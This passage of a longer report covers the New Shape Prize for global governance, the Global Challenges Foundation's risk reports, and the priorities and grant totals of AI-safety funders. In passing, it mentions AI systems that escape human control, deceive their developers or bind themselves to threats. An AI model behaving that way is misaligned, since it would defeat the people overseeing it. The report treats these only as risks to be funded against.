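When the Global Challenges Foundation announced the competition in November 2016, it asked for a framework for making international decisions and ruled out solutions to single problems. The framework had to address climate change, major environmental damage, violent conflict and extreme poverty, and entrants were to consider a growing world population. Anyone could enter. Mats Andersson, the foundation's vice-chair and a former head of a Swedish state pension fund, told the Brookings audience that he wanted models that could be put into practice within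 10 to 15 years.

Andersson also said that there were about 4,000 entrants from 150 countries by February 2017. These were presumably registrations, because the final count was 2,702 entries from 122 countries. The deadline slipped from May to September 2017, and the award from November 2017 to May 2018.

Dahl (2018), *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*, is a winner's account of the judging. Regional panels went through all the entries, and a global panel then picked semi-finalists. Dahl remembered about a hundred semi-finalists. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy and sent someone to the forum, put the number at around 60, closer to the number of titles in the Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library*. Fourteen finalists went to Stockholm. Each defended a proposal in private before a jury of eight, chaired by the governance scholar Maria Ivanova, and then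 presented it in public to more than 200 people. The jury included Anote Tong, a former president of Kiribati, which rising seas may make uninhabitable.

The finalists interpreted "governance" very loosely. One wanted a league of sustainable cities, another a system based on insurance, and a third a blockchain that would let people cooperate without a central authority. A team of lawyers and Earth scientists proposed treating the planet as a condominium, with a legal framework for the parts that everyone shares. Only one title in the library mentions existential risk, and that entry, which proposed a World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks, did not reach the final.

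On 29 May 2018 Andersson announced three winners, who received $600,000 each.

### The winning designs

Augusto Lopez-Claros, an economist, Arthur Lyon Dahl, a retired UN environment official, and Maja Groff, an international lawyer, proposed to rewrite the UN Charter. In their plan the General Assembly would eventually pass binding laws, at first only on peace and security and the global environment. For the foundation they then worked out which parts could come sooner, in *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* (2019). Their first step is a World Parliamentary Assembly of 579 members that would advise the General Assembly. A country's number of seats would be:

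seats = 579 × (share of world population + share of world income + 1/193) ÷ 3

The 579 seats are three times the UN's 193 members, so each country gets one seat, plus 193 times its share of the world's population, plus 193 times its share of the world's income. The United States, with about 4 per cent of the population and 25 per cent of the income, would have nearly 60 seats. India, with 18 per cent of the population and 3 per cent of the income, would have just over 40. Large countries would have far more weight than in the General Assembly, where each country has one vote, but an American would have several times the representation of an Indian. Rich countries might not join on any other terms, though this disparity is hard to reconcile with the aim of making the UN more democratic.

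The team also wanted each government to pay the UN a fixed share of national income. At 0.1 per cent, this would have raised $79.8 billion in 2017, compared with total UN revenue of about $48 billion in 2015. Under the proposal, a 0.05 per cent tax on currency trades would raise about $600 billion more a year from 2024.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues thought harder about adoption than Szombatfalvy had. The General Assembly could create the parliament as a subsidiary body without amending the Charter, or some 30 countries could set it up by treaty. They expected resistance from large states, especially those with vetoes, but reasoned that these states would find it hard to see an advisory body as a threat. That is probably true, but an advisory body also could not make anyone cut emissions or give up weapons. They were counting on it to gain authority over time, as the European Parliament, which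 they cite, did in developing from a body of national parliamentarians into an elected one. The European Parliament had the advantage of belonging to a community whose members had already accepted binding law.

Natalie Samarasinghe, then head of the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a charity that campaigns for a stronger UN, won with *A truly global partnership – helping the UN to do itself out of a job*. She wanted the UN to work with partners beyond national governments and to make itself less necessary. This would require less from the veto powers than a new Charter would, but it would also do less about the case that worried Szombatfalvy most, in which a powerful state refuses to act.

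The third winner, Soushiant Zanganehpour, had founded Swae, a company that builds software for group decisions. In his scheme, people submit proposals, AI helps them turn rough ideas into usable ones, and other participants discuss and rank the results before they reach decision-makers. The scheme uses AI as a tool and does not address it as a danger. It might help with an old difficulty of global democracy, that millions of people cannot all speak in one meeting. But whoever runs the software has some say over which proposals rise, and a government can ignore the top-ranked proposal.

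### After the ceremony

The three awards totalled $1.8 million, or 36 per cent of the sum announced. It is unclear what happened to the other $3.2 million, though some of it may have gone towards the foundation's further spending on the project after the ceremony. Andersson had spoken only of money "set aside", but outsiders could easily have expected the full sum to go to prizes. *Prize competition for innovative models of global governance* (2017), a notice from the UNPA Campaign, which wants a UN parliamentary assembly, gave the prize money as $5 million.

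In June 2018 the foundation set up five international working groups to improve on the ideas from the competition. They had about four months to prepare models to present in Paris that November, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *The New Shape Process (NSP)* (2018). One group, called "Getting from here to there", included members of Democracy Without Borders and worked on how to get the models adopted. It became Together First, a campaign for better global governance that launched in Paris with UNA-UK as its coordinator. More than 150 non-governmental organisations joined. According to *Together First*, published by the women's organisation SIGBI, the foundation provided core funding for UNA-UK.

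The campaign produced *How to save the world* (2019), in which Sam Daws, a UN specialist at Oxford, identified ten barriers to carrying out global solutions and ways to overcome them. An 18-month consultation followed. UNA-UK reports that the UN's consultation for its 75th anniversary and *Our Common Agenda*, the UN Secretary-General's 2021 reform plan, reflected the campaign's priorities.

This is the best evidence that the prize affected an official process, and it is fairly weak. UNA-UK ran the campaign, and many other groups were asking the UN for similar things. The prize could plausibly have had influence through Samarasinghe, who became chief of strategy for the anniversary consultation, but she would have been a strong candidate for that post without it.

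The first winning team turned its entry into a book, which Cambridge University Press published in 2020 under the same title. Members of the Global Governance Forum, an organisation that promotes the team's ideas, work closely with the foundation on further proposals. Samarasinghe is now one of the foundation's senior advisers, and by May 2026 she was also running the Public Engagement Platform for Climate Action, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Expert Voices on Atrocity Prevention Episode 55* (2026).

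No government or international body is known to have adopted any of the three models. The UN has no parliamentary assembly and no income from a currency tax. Its members agreed on a long list of reforms in the Pact for the Future in September 2024, but they created neither. Andersson's deadline of 10 to 15 years falls between about 2027 and 2032, so it has not yet passed, but none of the models looks close to adoption.

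### What one competition can teach

The prize was a cheap way to collect ideas, at about $670 in prize money per entry, but nearly all of the entrants' work was unpaid. If each entry took 40 hours, entrants worked about 108,000 hours in total, or more than 50 years of full-time labour.

It is less clear that the competition found anything new. *Prize Philanthropy*, a guide for donors from Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, credits prizes with finding new ideas and new people, and with building networks. The New Shape Prize did well at building networks, since Together First grew out of it. But two of the three awards went to people who had worked on or around the UN for years. The idea of a people's assembly is older than the UN itself, and by 2018 more than 1,500 parliamentarians from 123 countries had backed a campaign for one. Lopez-Claros and colleagues present this support as a sign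 of political appetite, but it could equally show that an idea can be widely endorsed for decades and still make no progress.

Prizes are easiest to defend when the sponsor can check the result. A donor who offers money for an aircraft that can cross the Atlantic can see whether one does. A jury that reads a plan for a world parliament can judge whether it is clear and fair, but not whether it would work, because finding out would take the consent of governments and many years. So the competition partly tested Szombatfalvy's fourth premise, by showing that people can write detailed designs, but hardly tested the fifth.

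Expert commissions have also struggled to get their proposals adopted, so the lack of adoption is only weak evidence against prizes in particular. Panellists at the Stockholm forum recalled that even the moderate proposals of the Commission on Global Governance, published in 1995, had little effect. Nobody can tell from one competition, with nothing to compare it with, whether the designs, the promotion or the politics prevented adoption. Politics seems the most likely explanation. If so, the foundation might have learned more by asking entrants how to win over a reluctant great power.

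### A small foundation with a wide remit

The foundation has also funded research on a modest scale, with grants of €10,000 each for a set of overviews on catastrophic risks and their governance. The subjects included weapons of mass destruction, the security effects of climate change, and the links between natural disasters and political violence. In one overview, two researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk surveyed the international rules for eight hazards. They found clusters of regulation, often of doubtful effectiveness, for nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but mostly gaps for AI, asteroids and very large volcanic eruptions.

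They also suggested "tail risk treaties", under which states would agree in advance to step up action quickly if early warning signs of a catastrophe appeared. This idea is more modest than a world parliament and in some ways cleverer, because governments might accept a demanding duty more readily while they think they will never have to carry it out. They could also refuse when the time came.

The foundation's aims have become more modest too. Szombatfalvy wanted a supranational authority with its own police. The Global Challenges Foundation now says in *About* that its mission is to "facilitate the changes needed in global governance", and it works by bringing people together, raising awareness and arguing for reform. Jens Orback, a former Swedish minister who advises the foundation, writes about adapting the current system of cooperation in *Forward* (2026), his introduction to the latest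 risk report. He argues from his experience as the youngest sibling and the smallest child in the classroom that rules protect those who would lose a contest of strength. Small states have the same reason to want rules, but the strongest states, whose consent matters most, have less reason to want them.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Organisation* lists seven staff, including separate heads for climate and for common security. None of their titles mentions AI. Most of the seven board members come from finance or business journalism. The specialists in global governance are mainly advisers.

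Neither that page nor the account of its work gives a figure for annual spending, and the original gift allows only a rough guess. If the SEK 500 million were still intact and the foundation spent 4 per cent a year, its annual budget would be SEK 20 million, or about $2 million. It may have received more money since or spent some of the capital, so the true figure could be quite different. Even a budget several times larger than $2 million would be small beside the sums that Coefficient Giving commits to AI and biosecurity.

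### How the list of risks has changed

For years the foundation has published reports on the gravest risks, at one stage with researchers at Oxford. Its lists have varied a good deal:

| Year and document | Risks |
|---|---|
| 2009, Szombatfalvy's book | Climate change; other environmental damage; political violence, including weapons of mass destruction; poverty |
| 2015, *12 Risks with infinite impact* | Climate change; ecological catastrophe; nuclear war; pandemics; collapse of the global system; asteroids; supervolcanoes; synthetic biology; nanotechnology; AI; unknown consequences; bad global governance |
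| 2016, prize announcement | Climate change; major environmental damage; violent conflict, including weapons of mass destruction; extreme poverty; population growth as a further consideration |
| 2026 report | Climate change; biodiversity collapse; weapons of mass destruction; AI in military decision-making; near-Earth asteroids |

Climate, the environment and war appear on every list. Poverty and population growth, which mattered so much to Szombatfalvy, are no longer on the latest one. Pandemics no longer have their own heading either, which is surprising so soon after COVID-19.

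Orback presents the five as today's most threatening risks, which is hard to reconcile with Berger's low ranking of asteroids in 2014. Asteroids may be on the list partly because they suit the foundation's theme. They are an example of governance that works, since astronomers in many countries already share their observations through a warning network that the UN endorsed.

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) appeared in December 2025. The foundation reports that the authors all agree on the need for better global governance. Their agreement carries less weight because the foundation chose them. Two of them, Johan Rockström and David Obura, are also its senior advisers.

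In the chapter on AI, *How is AI integrated in military decision-making* (2026), the political scientist Denise Garcia discusses software that sorts intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. The software may give wrong answers in situations unlike those in its training data, or an enemy may feed it false information. Because it works fast, commanders have less time to notice errors, and each side feels it must keep up with the other. The worst case involves nuclear forces, where a false alarm could lead a president to authorise a strike before anyone understood what had happened. A country might also doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, giving it a reason to fire early.

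Garcia proposes that states agree on a common framework for assessing the risks, more openness about military AI, legal accountability and human oversight. Progress has been slow, and UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2017 without a binding agreement. A resolution on military AI won 165 votes to two in November 2024, but the principles on its use that more than 50 states have endorsed are voluntary.

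Karnofsky was concerned about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Garcia warns instead that people could start a machine-driven escalation and end up watching a war they can no longer control. Unreliable tools and frightened rivals reacting to each other could cause this, even if no system had aims of its own.

The two dangers call for different work. A treaty that kept AI out of nuclear command would remove some of Garcia's worst cases but would do little about a dangerous system in a company's data centre. Better methods for making AI do what its designers intend would help with such a system, but two military systems that worked exactly as intended could still lead to a war that neither side wanted.

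## The stated priorities of other funders

Other funders are also divided between making AI systems safer and improving the institutions around them. The Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, Schmidt Sciences and a coalition called Humanity AI have described their aims in strategy pages and calls for proposals, many from 2025 and 2026. Funders write these texts partly to attract applicants, other donors or public support, so the wording is often broad. The texts still show that some funders want to restrict AI development, while at least one pays to speed parts of it up.

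### Where these funders came from

In 2015, the year after the Future of Life Institute opened, Elon Musk gave it $10 million, which paid for its first round of research grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth roughly $660 million at the time. That year the institute announced a $25 million programme for research on existential risk from AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, introduced the programme in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Future of Life Institute's $25M Grants Program for Existential Risk Reduction*.

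Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2020 he pledged to donate a minimum amount every year for five years, with the minimum tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. The minimum for 2024 was $42 million, the value of 20,000 ether at the year's lowest price of $2,100. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported that he had funded $51 million of grants. He has kept giving since the pledge ended. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for the last years before advanced AI, he replied that he did not, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was not obvious what to spend it on.

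Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018, and it moves most of its money by recommending grants to wealthy donors, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that four founders set up in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It later became Polaris Ventures and had assets of around $200 million in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

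The members of Humanity AI are much older or broader institutions, and most came to AI from other subjects. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) records that ten foundations announced the coalition on 14 October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. They are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. The pledge averages $10 million a year from each. Members make some grants separately and others together, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, so the total may include grants that a member would have made anyway.

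| Funder | Main risks | Remedies | Grantees | Wants AI slowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Loss of control over AI; people replaced by it | Public campaigning, moral limits, new institutions | Charities, religious groups, media makers, universities | Yes, for the most powerful systems |
| Tallinn | Extinction from AI | Legal limits, controls in hardware, helpful uses of AI | Charities and some companies | Yes |
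| Longview | Advanced AI, nuclear weapons | Varies by grant | Groups its staff seek out | No clear position |
| Macroscopic | Conflict between AI systems, malicious misuse, AI suffering | Research and governance | Research centres and some companies | No clear position |
| Schmidt Sciences | Failures of the most capable AI systems | Technical research | Mainly academics | No |
| Humanity AI | Lost work, weaker democracy, power in few hands | Policy research, journalism, public debate | Think tanks, universities, civil society | Wants it redirected |

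### Which risks

AI now dominates the stated priorities of nearly all these funders. The Future of Life Institute says it also aims to reduce the dangers of biotechnology and nuclear technology, but its recent calls for proposals are about AI. Longview is the exception because it runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy as well as its Frontier AI Fund. It has also raised private money for work on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences.

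Tallinn's interests have widened. In its 2025 call, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered a main track and two smaller ones for projects that protect freedom and fairness. In 2026 it added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement", each with $2 million to $4 million. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, people's treatment of animals today may influence the values that developers build into AI, and more intelligent people might be able to keep pace with AI. The climate round is less closely tied to AI. Its organisers say that AI's effect on the environment is currently tiny, and they accept projects unrelated to AI.

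Macroscopic has the most unusual priorities. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists the funder's aims as reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving the welfare of AI systems. One past grantee is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale. For a donor whose main concern is suffering, a future in which a cruel ruler controlled billions of people, or billions of digital minds able to feel pain, could be worse than extinction. Such a donor may put less money into preventing extinction and more into keeping AI away from people who would use it cruelly.

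The interest in cooperation has a similar origin. Two AI systems negotiating for rival states could each bind itself to carry out a threat unless the other gives way. If both do so before learning of the other's decision, both have to carry out their threats, although each state would rather have backed down. Both systems would have followed their instructions, as in the military escalation that Garcia fears. In 2021 Macroscopic, under its first name, committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how advanced AI systems can cooperate for everyone's benefit. It also committed $3 million to a laboratory on the same subject at Carnegie Mellon University.

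Humanity AI's members mostly have other concerns. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists their five areas as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. They want AI to improve people's work without replacing them, to protect artists, and to strengthen democratic freedoms. One can support all this without believing that AI could kill anyone. A method for stopping AI systems from deceiving their developers would not restore the job of a translator replaced by software that works perfectly. Likewise, giving workers a fair share of AI's profits would do little to stop a system that had escaped human control.

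Most of these harms fall short of a global catastrophe, but the two agendas overlap where a few companies or governments gain lasting power over everyone else. Through its Fairness Track, the Survival and Flourishing Fund looks for ways to resist monopoly in advanced AI and to give poorer countries a say in governing it. Both aims would suit Humanity AI well. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* goes further and calls fairness and freedom an "indispensable stepping-stone" to reducing future risks to humanity. It gives little argument for this, but one plausible reason is that a ruler or company that nobody can check is free to ignore warnings about safety.

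The MacArthur Foundation joined the coalition four years after announcing that it would stop funding work on nuclear weapons, a plainly catastrophic danger. Its membership shows that a funder can change subjects and still work on technology and public safety.

### Which remedy

Schmidt Sciences relies mainly on technical research. According to the listing *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, its main call of 2026 was for ways to understand, predict and control the risks of frontier AI (the most capable systems at any time) so that people could deploy these systems safely. A second call covered interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). A third, run with Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others, covered groups of AI systems that interact. This research is close to the work Karnofsky wanted to fund in 2016.

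Tallinn, by contrast, emphasises rules. Manifund lists his preferred restrictions as certification for data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. Liability would make a developer pay after causing harm, while a veto committee could stop a project before it starts. He also wants constructive work, including medical AI and tools that help people think.

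Some of this work belongs to both technical research and governance. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a grant round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. These would be devices built into AI hardware that either let outsiders check how the owner uses it or block forbidden uses. A country that had agreed to limit AI training could then prove to its rivals that it was keeping its word. Szombatfalvy complained that nobody punishes states for breaking their promises, and although the hardware would not punish them either, it might reveal when they had done so.

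The fund has also announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which rival AI companies help check one another's security under independent supervision. Unlike the jury of the New Shape Prize, the judges can see whether the winner has met the prize's conditions. The inspections also need the consent of only a few companies, which is far easier to get than the consent of every great power.

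The Future of Life Institute ran a competition closer to Szombatfalvy's in 2024. It asked for designs for global institutions to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can do, and selected six, according to the listing site Granted AI. Since then it has focused more on building public demand. A funding call with a February 2025 deadline offered up to $5 million for educating and organising groups that AI affects.

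A year later the institute held a competition for religious projects, offering up to $1.5 million in total grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* required applicants to name moral "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. The 16 winners include a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries that will draw up such limits, and a group of Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa who will write a declaration on AI. Winners cannot use the grants for lobbying.

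This approach at least addresses the weakest part of Szombatfalvy's plan, the assumption that leaders would adopt a good design once the public understood the dangers. Large congregations can pressure politicians in a way that a prize-winning essay cannot. But the winners represent very different traditions, and may agree that AI needs moral limits without agreeing on what they are. It is also too early to tell whether sermons, podcasts and declarations will change any government's policy.

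Humanity AI is also interested in public opinion but relies more on experts and reporters. MacArthur's first grants in support of Humanity AI included $2 million for the Brookings Institution's work on AI policy, $1 million for the Pulitzer Center's network of journalists who investigate AI, and $1 million for research on how to measure AI's effects on the economy and jobs.

### Which grantees

The remedy a funder favours partly determines who gets its money. Schmidt Sciences needs laboratories, so it offers awards large enough to run one, up to $1 million in one tier and $5 million or more in the other. The Future of Life Institute used to support many young academics too. Its Buterin fellowship pays for five years of a PhD, with a stipend of up to $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain or Canada, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship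 2026*. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reviewed the programme, but it has kept open a fund for people who make videos and other media about AI's dangers.

Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn can support charities in any country except those "considered adversarial to the US", and companies mainly in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The restriction on charities presumably excludes groups in China, one of the two leading AI powers. That is an awkward gap for a funder that wants worldwide limits on AI, although American law and politics may leave it little choice. Tallinn also admits that history influenced his choices. When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew about it lived around San Francisco, with a few more in Oxford, so he found people to work with in those places.

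Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic usually look for grantees themselves. Longview starts with a long list from its researchers and outside experts, and asks early on what would happen if it did not recommend the grant. This is a sensible question about counterfactual impact, but it shows little about which kinds of organisation Longview prefers.

Humanity AI's members say they want to hear from the people AI affects most. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* argues that these communities often have the clearest vision of a fairer future, and promises a $10 million open call for mid-2026. MacArthur's first grants went mostly to established institutions, including Brookings and the London School of Economics. These institutions can spend $2 million quickly and well, but their staff are not the people most likely to lose their jobs to AI.

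### Whether to slow down

The Future of Life Institute has changed its position on AI development more than any other funder in the group. In an older text about its research grants, it argued that the way to a safer future was "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research, which might take decades. In 2023 it organised an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and it now campaigns against what it calls the AGI race. Its earlier point about the time needed for safety research also gives a reason for the change. If dangerous AI may arrive much sooner than the research can be completed, AI development has to slow down for the research to finish first.

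The institute favours AI that people use as a tool, for instance to cure diseases, and opposes systems that act on their own, surpass people at most tasks and could escape human control. The distinction is harder to apply between these extremes, because a company can turn a capable model into an autonomous agent by giving it goals and access to other software.

Tallinn also wants limits. In 2023 he favoured a government cap on the computing power used to train new models, according to Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*. He had invested in Anthropic and thought it more careful than its rivals, but still considered its models too risky. One advantage of a cap is that officials can measure computing power more easily than danger. But it would weaken as better methods let developers train stronger models with the same computing power, and a cap in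 one country would not bind developers elsewhere.

Schmidt Sciences funds research on AI safety, but much of its wider AI portfolio aims to make AI more capable or more useful to science. These goals are consistent if safety research can keep up with the capabilities that its other grants help to advance. Schmidt Sciences does not explain in its calls for proposals what should happen if safety research falls behind.

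Humanity AI's members say that Silicon Valley's vision for AI is "not inevitable", and they want the public to have more say in where the technology goes. That could slow AI down, for example if workers won a right to refuse automation, but a slowdown is not a stated goal. Macroscopic has invested in Anthropic too. The published aims of Macroscopic and Longview don't make clear whether either would support a slowdown.

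### Aims that almost anyone could share

Some funders state their priorities so broadly that outsiders can learn very little about what they will fund. Macroscopic Ventures' page on the jobs site Idealist describes a future "guided by reason and compassion", which no rival funder would oppose. The same is true of Schmidt's goal of trustworthy AI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's goal of the flourishing of sentient life, and Humanity AI's promise to hold developers to "the highest standards". Under that last priority, a foundation could pay for tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, or for a campaign against police use of face recognition. Both are reasonable projects, but only the first is mainly about catastrophe.

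A statement of priorities is more useful if it excludes views that other funders might hold. Tallinn's support for off-switches meets this test because a donor who thinks regulation will do more harm than good would reject it. Macroscopic's interest in AI welfare also meets it, since that interest makes sense only if AI systems might be able to suffer. It is harder to tell what Longview's wording excludes, partly because its recommendations have to suit many clients, who may disagree about regulation.

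Even specific priorities may not bind the people who choose the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets its assessors support projects outside Tallinn's list. For 2026 it expected the Freedom Track to receive $2 million to $4 million and the Main Track several times as much, but in the published results the Freedom Track was the largest.

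## What grant records show about amounts and concentration

Outsiders can check funders' stated priorities by adding up their grants to see how much money each risk receives and how far a field depends on one funder. But these figures are hard to calculate. For AI safety work in 2025 and 2026, for example, the largest funder's estimated share ranges from about half to more than four-fifths, depending on the data.

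### How people compile the databases

Coefficient Giving keeps a public grants list for each of its funds. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these lists include the "vast majority" of grants. Staff usually add a grant within a few months, though they may wait for the recipient to announce it first. They leave out a few grants whose publication could endanger the recipient or make its work much less effective, and they sometimes combine similar grants in one entry. Until mid-2025, they also wrote a short page about most grants.

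Manifund publishes two compilations that cover many funders. Its bulletin has a table of each funder's yearly giving, pieced together from public lists, job adverts and private messages. Trace, a database it launched in August 2026, collects individual grants from funders' websites, American tax returns and recipients' own disclosures. By November, Trace covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund enters its best guess where a funder reports nothing. For one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists a total of $47 million but itemises only 9 per cent of it.

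Some of Trace's data comes from an earlier site by Vipul Naik, who asks users to treat his figures as preliminary and not fully vetted. The *EA Grants Database*, another volunteer project, uses a script to copy what funders publish. Soon after it opened, one reader noticed that several months of Coefficient Giving's grants were missing, and another pointed out that the smallest entries looked like copying errors. The database's creator fixed both problems.

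Gaps in grant records can change the conclusions drawn from them. In 2025 a volunteer updated historical totals for effective altruism funders, doubling some half-year figures to estimate the full year, and found that giving had fallen steadily since 2022. Readers replied that Open Philanthropy's list might be missing as much as half of its catastrophic-risk spending for 2025, and that the totals left out several other funders. The decline disappeared after the volunteer added better figures.

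### Missing grants, long grants and double counting

The largest recent grants are among those missing from the records. On 1 November 2026, Manifund found $287 million of grants for that year in the two Coefficient Giving funds most relevant to AI, but Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August alone.

Grants that last several years also make annual totals harder to compare. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together the grants add about $138 million to the year's commitments but pay for about $58 million of work a year, if the groups spend the money evenly. Commitments could therefore drop in 2027 even if both groups keep spending at the same rate.

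Funders can also announce far more than they have paid out. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million.

Regranting inflates totals when a database counts the same money twice. If a foundation gives $1 million to a fund, which passes it on to a laboratory, a database that lists both grants shows $2 million, though the laboratory received only $1 million. Coefficient Giving, for example, gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has since made about $9 million of grants itself. Compilers can delete one of the two entries, but if the regranted sum came from several donors, deleting the regrant also removes the other donors' money.

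### Coefficient Giving's growth

Subject to those cautions, Coefficient Giving's own totals are the best evidence of how fast the field has grown. They include grants it has not yet listed publicly.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

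Berger ranked biosecurity first and AI third in 2014, but AI now receives more than five times as much money as biosecurity. The ratio was already 5.6 to 1 in 2024, before the recent expansion, and was 5.4 to 1 in 2025. Funding for the two grew at about the same rate, which widened the gap in dollars.

Within AI, funding for technical research has grown fastest. It rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, after staff published a detailed call for proposals. If Coefficient Giving counted these sums in the same way as the totals above, technical research's share of AI funding rose from 27 to 45 per cent.

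In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that would need large sums only later. Six months later, AI giving was on course to almost triple. Much of the growth comes from very large grants. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that the organisation has ever made date from 2026.

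The biggest of these went to Resolution, a new organisation that works on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, leads it. According to Resolution's launch announcement, several colleagues from the institute and researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus joined him. The team needs a lot of computing power as well as staff because it wants AI to do part of the theoretical research.

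Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that only $108 million of the grant is firm. The other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. News stories and databases are likely to record the full $160 million. Some of the money may also appear in a database a second time later, because the firm part includes a small budget for regranting.

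The firm part of the grant alone is more than two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving committed to all technical safety research in 2025. The decision took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution has no other funder for now, but it hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results. A large single grant lets a team hire quickly and pay well, but it also lets one funder decide whether the work continues.

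### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away far less, but publishes a fuller list. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of grants from Tallinn's money. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere, so his minimum payout was about $25 million.

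The fund does not label its grants by cause, and most are for general support. To estimate how the money was split between causes, a volunteer looked at the websites of all 89 recipients and assigned each to one or two causes based on its work over the previous two years. The low estimate for a cause counted only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly on it. The high estimate added the full grant of every organisation that did some work on it. The volunteer then averaged the two estimates.

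| Cause | Low estimate | High estimate | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $30.6 million | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $1.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.1 million | 6% |

Doubtful classifications hardly affect AI's share, which ranges from 82 to 89 per cent, but they matter more for the small categories. The low estimate for biosecurity is the sum of two grants, both received by SecureBio: $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and $754,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity group. The low estimate for other catastrophic risks is $30,000, equal to the grant to ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

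Looking only at recent work was sensible because several older recipients have moved into AI. The shift towards AI could therefore be due to the fund choosing AI groups more often or to groups it already supported changing subject. The volunteer believed earlier rounds were more varied but had not analysed them as closely.

### Measuring concentration

Funding concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from its largest funder or few largest funders. Manifund's bulletin can be used for a worked example on AI safety. Besides funders already described, it lists the Astralis Foundation, which pools donations for work mainly in Europe and Asia; Lightcone Commons, a shared grant process launched in July 2026; the GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor set up; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund.

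| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 forecast, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
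| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
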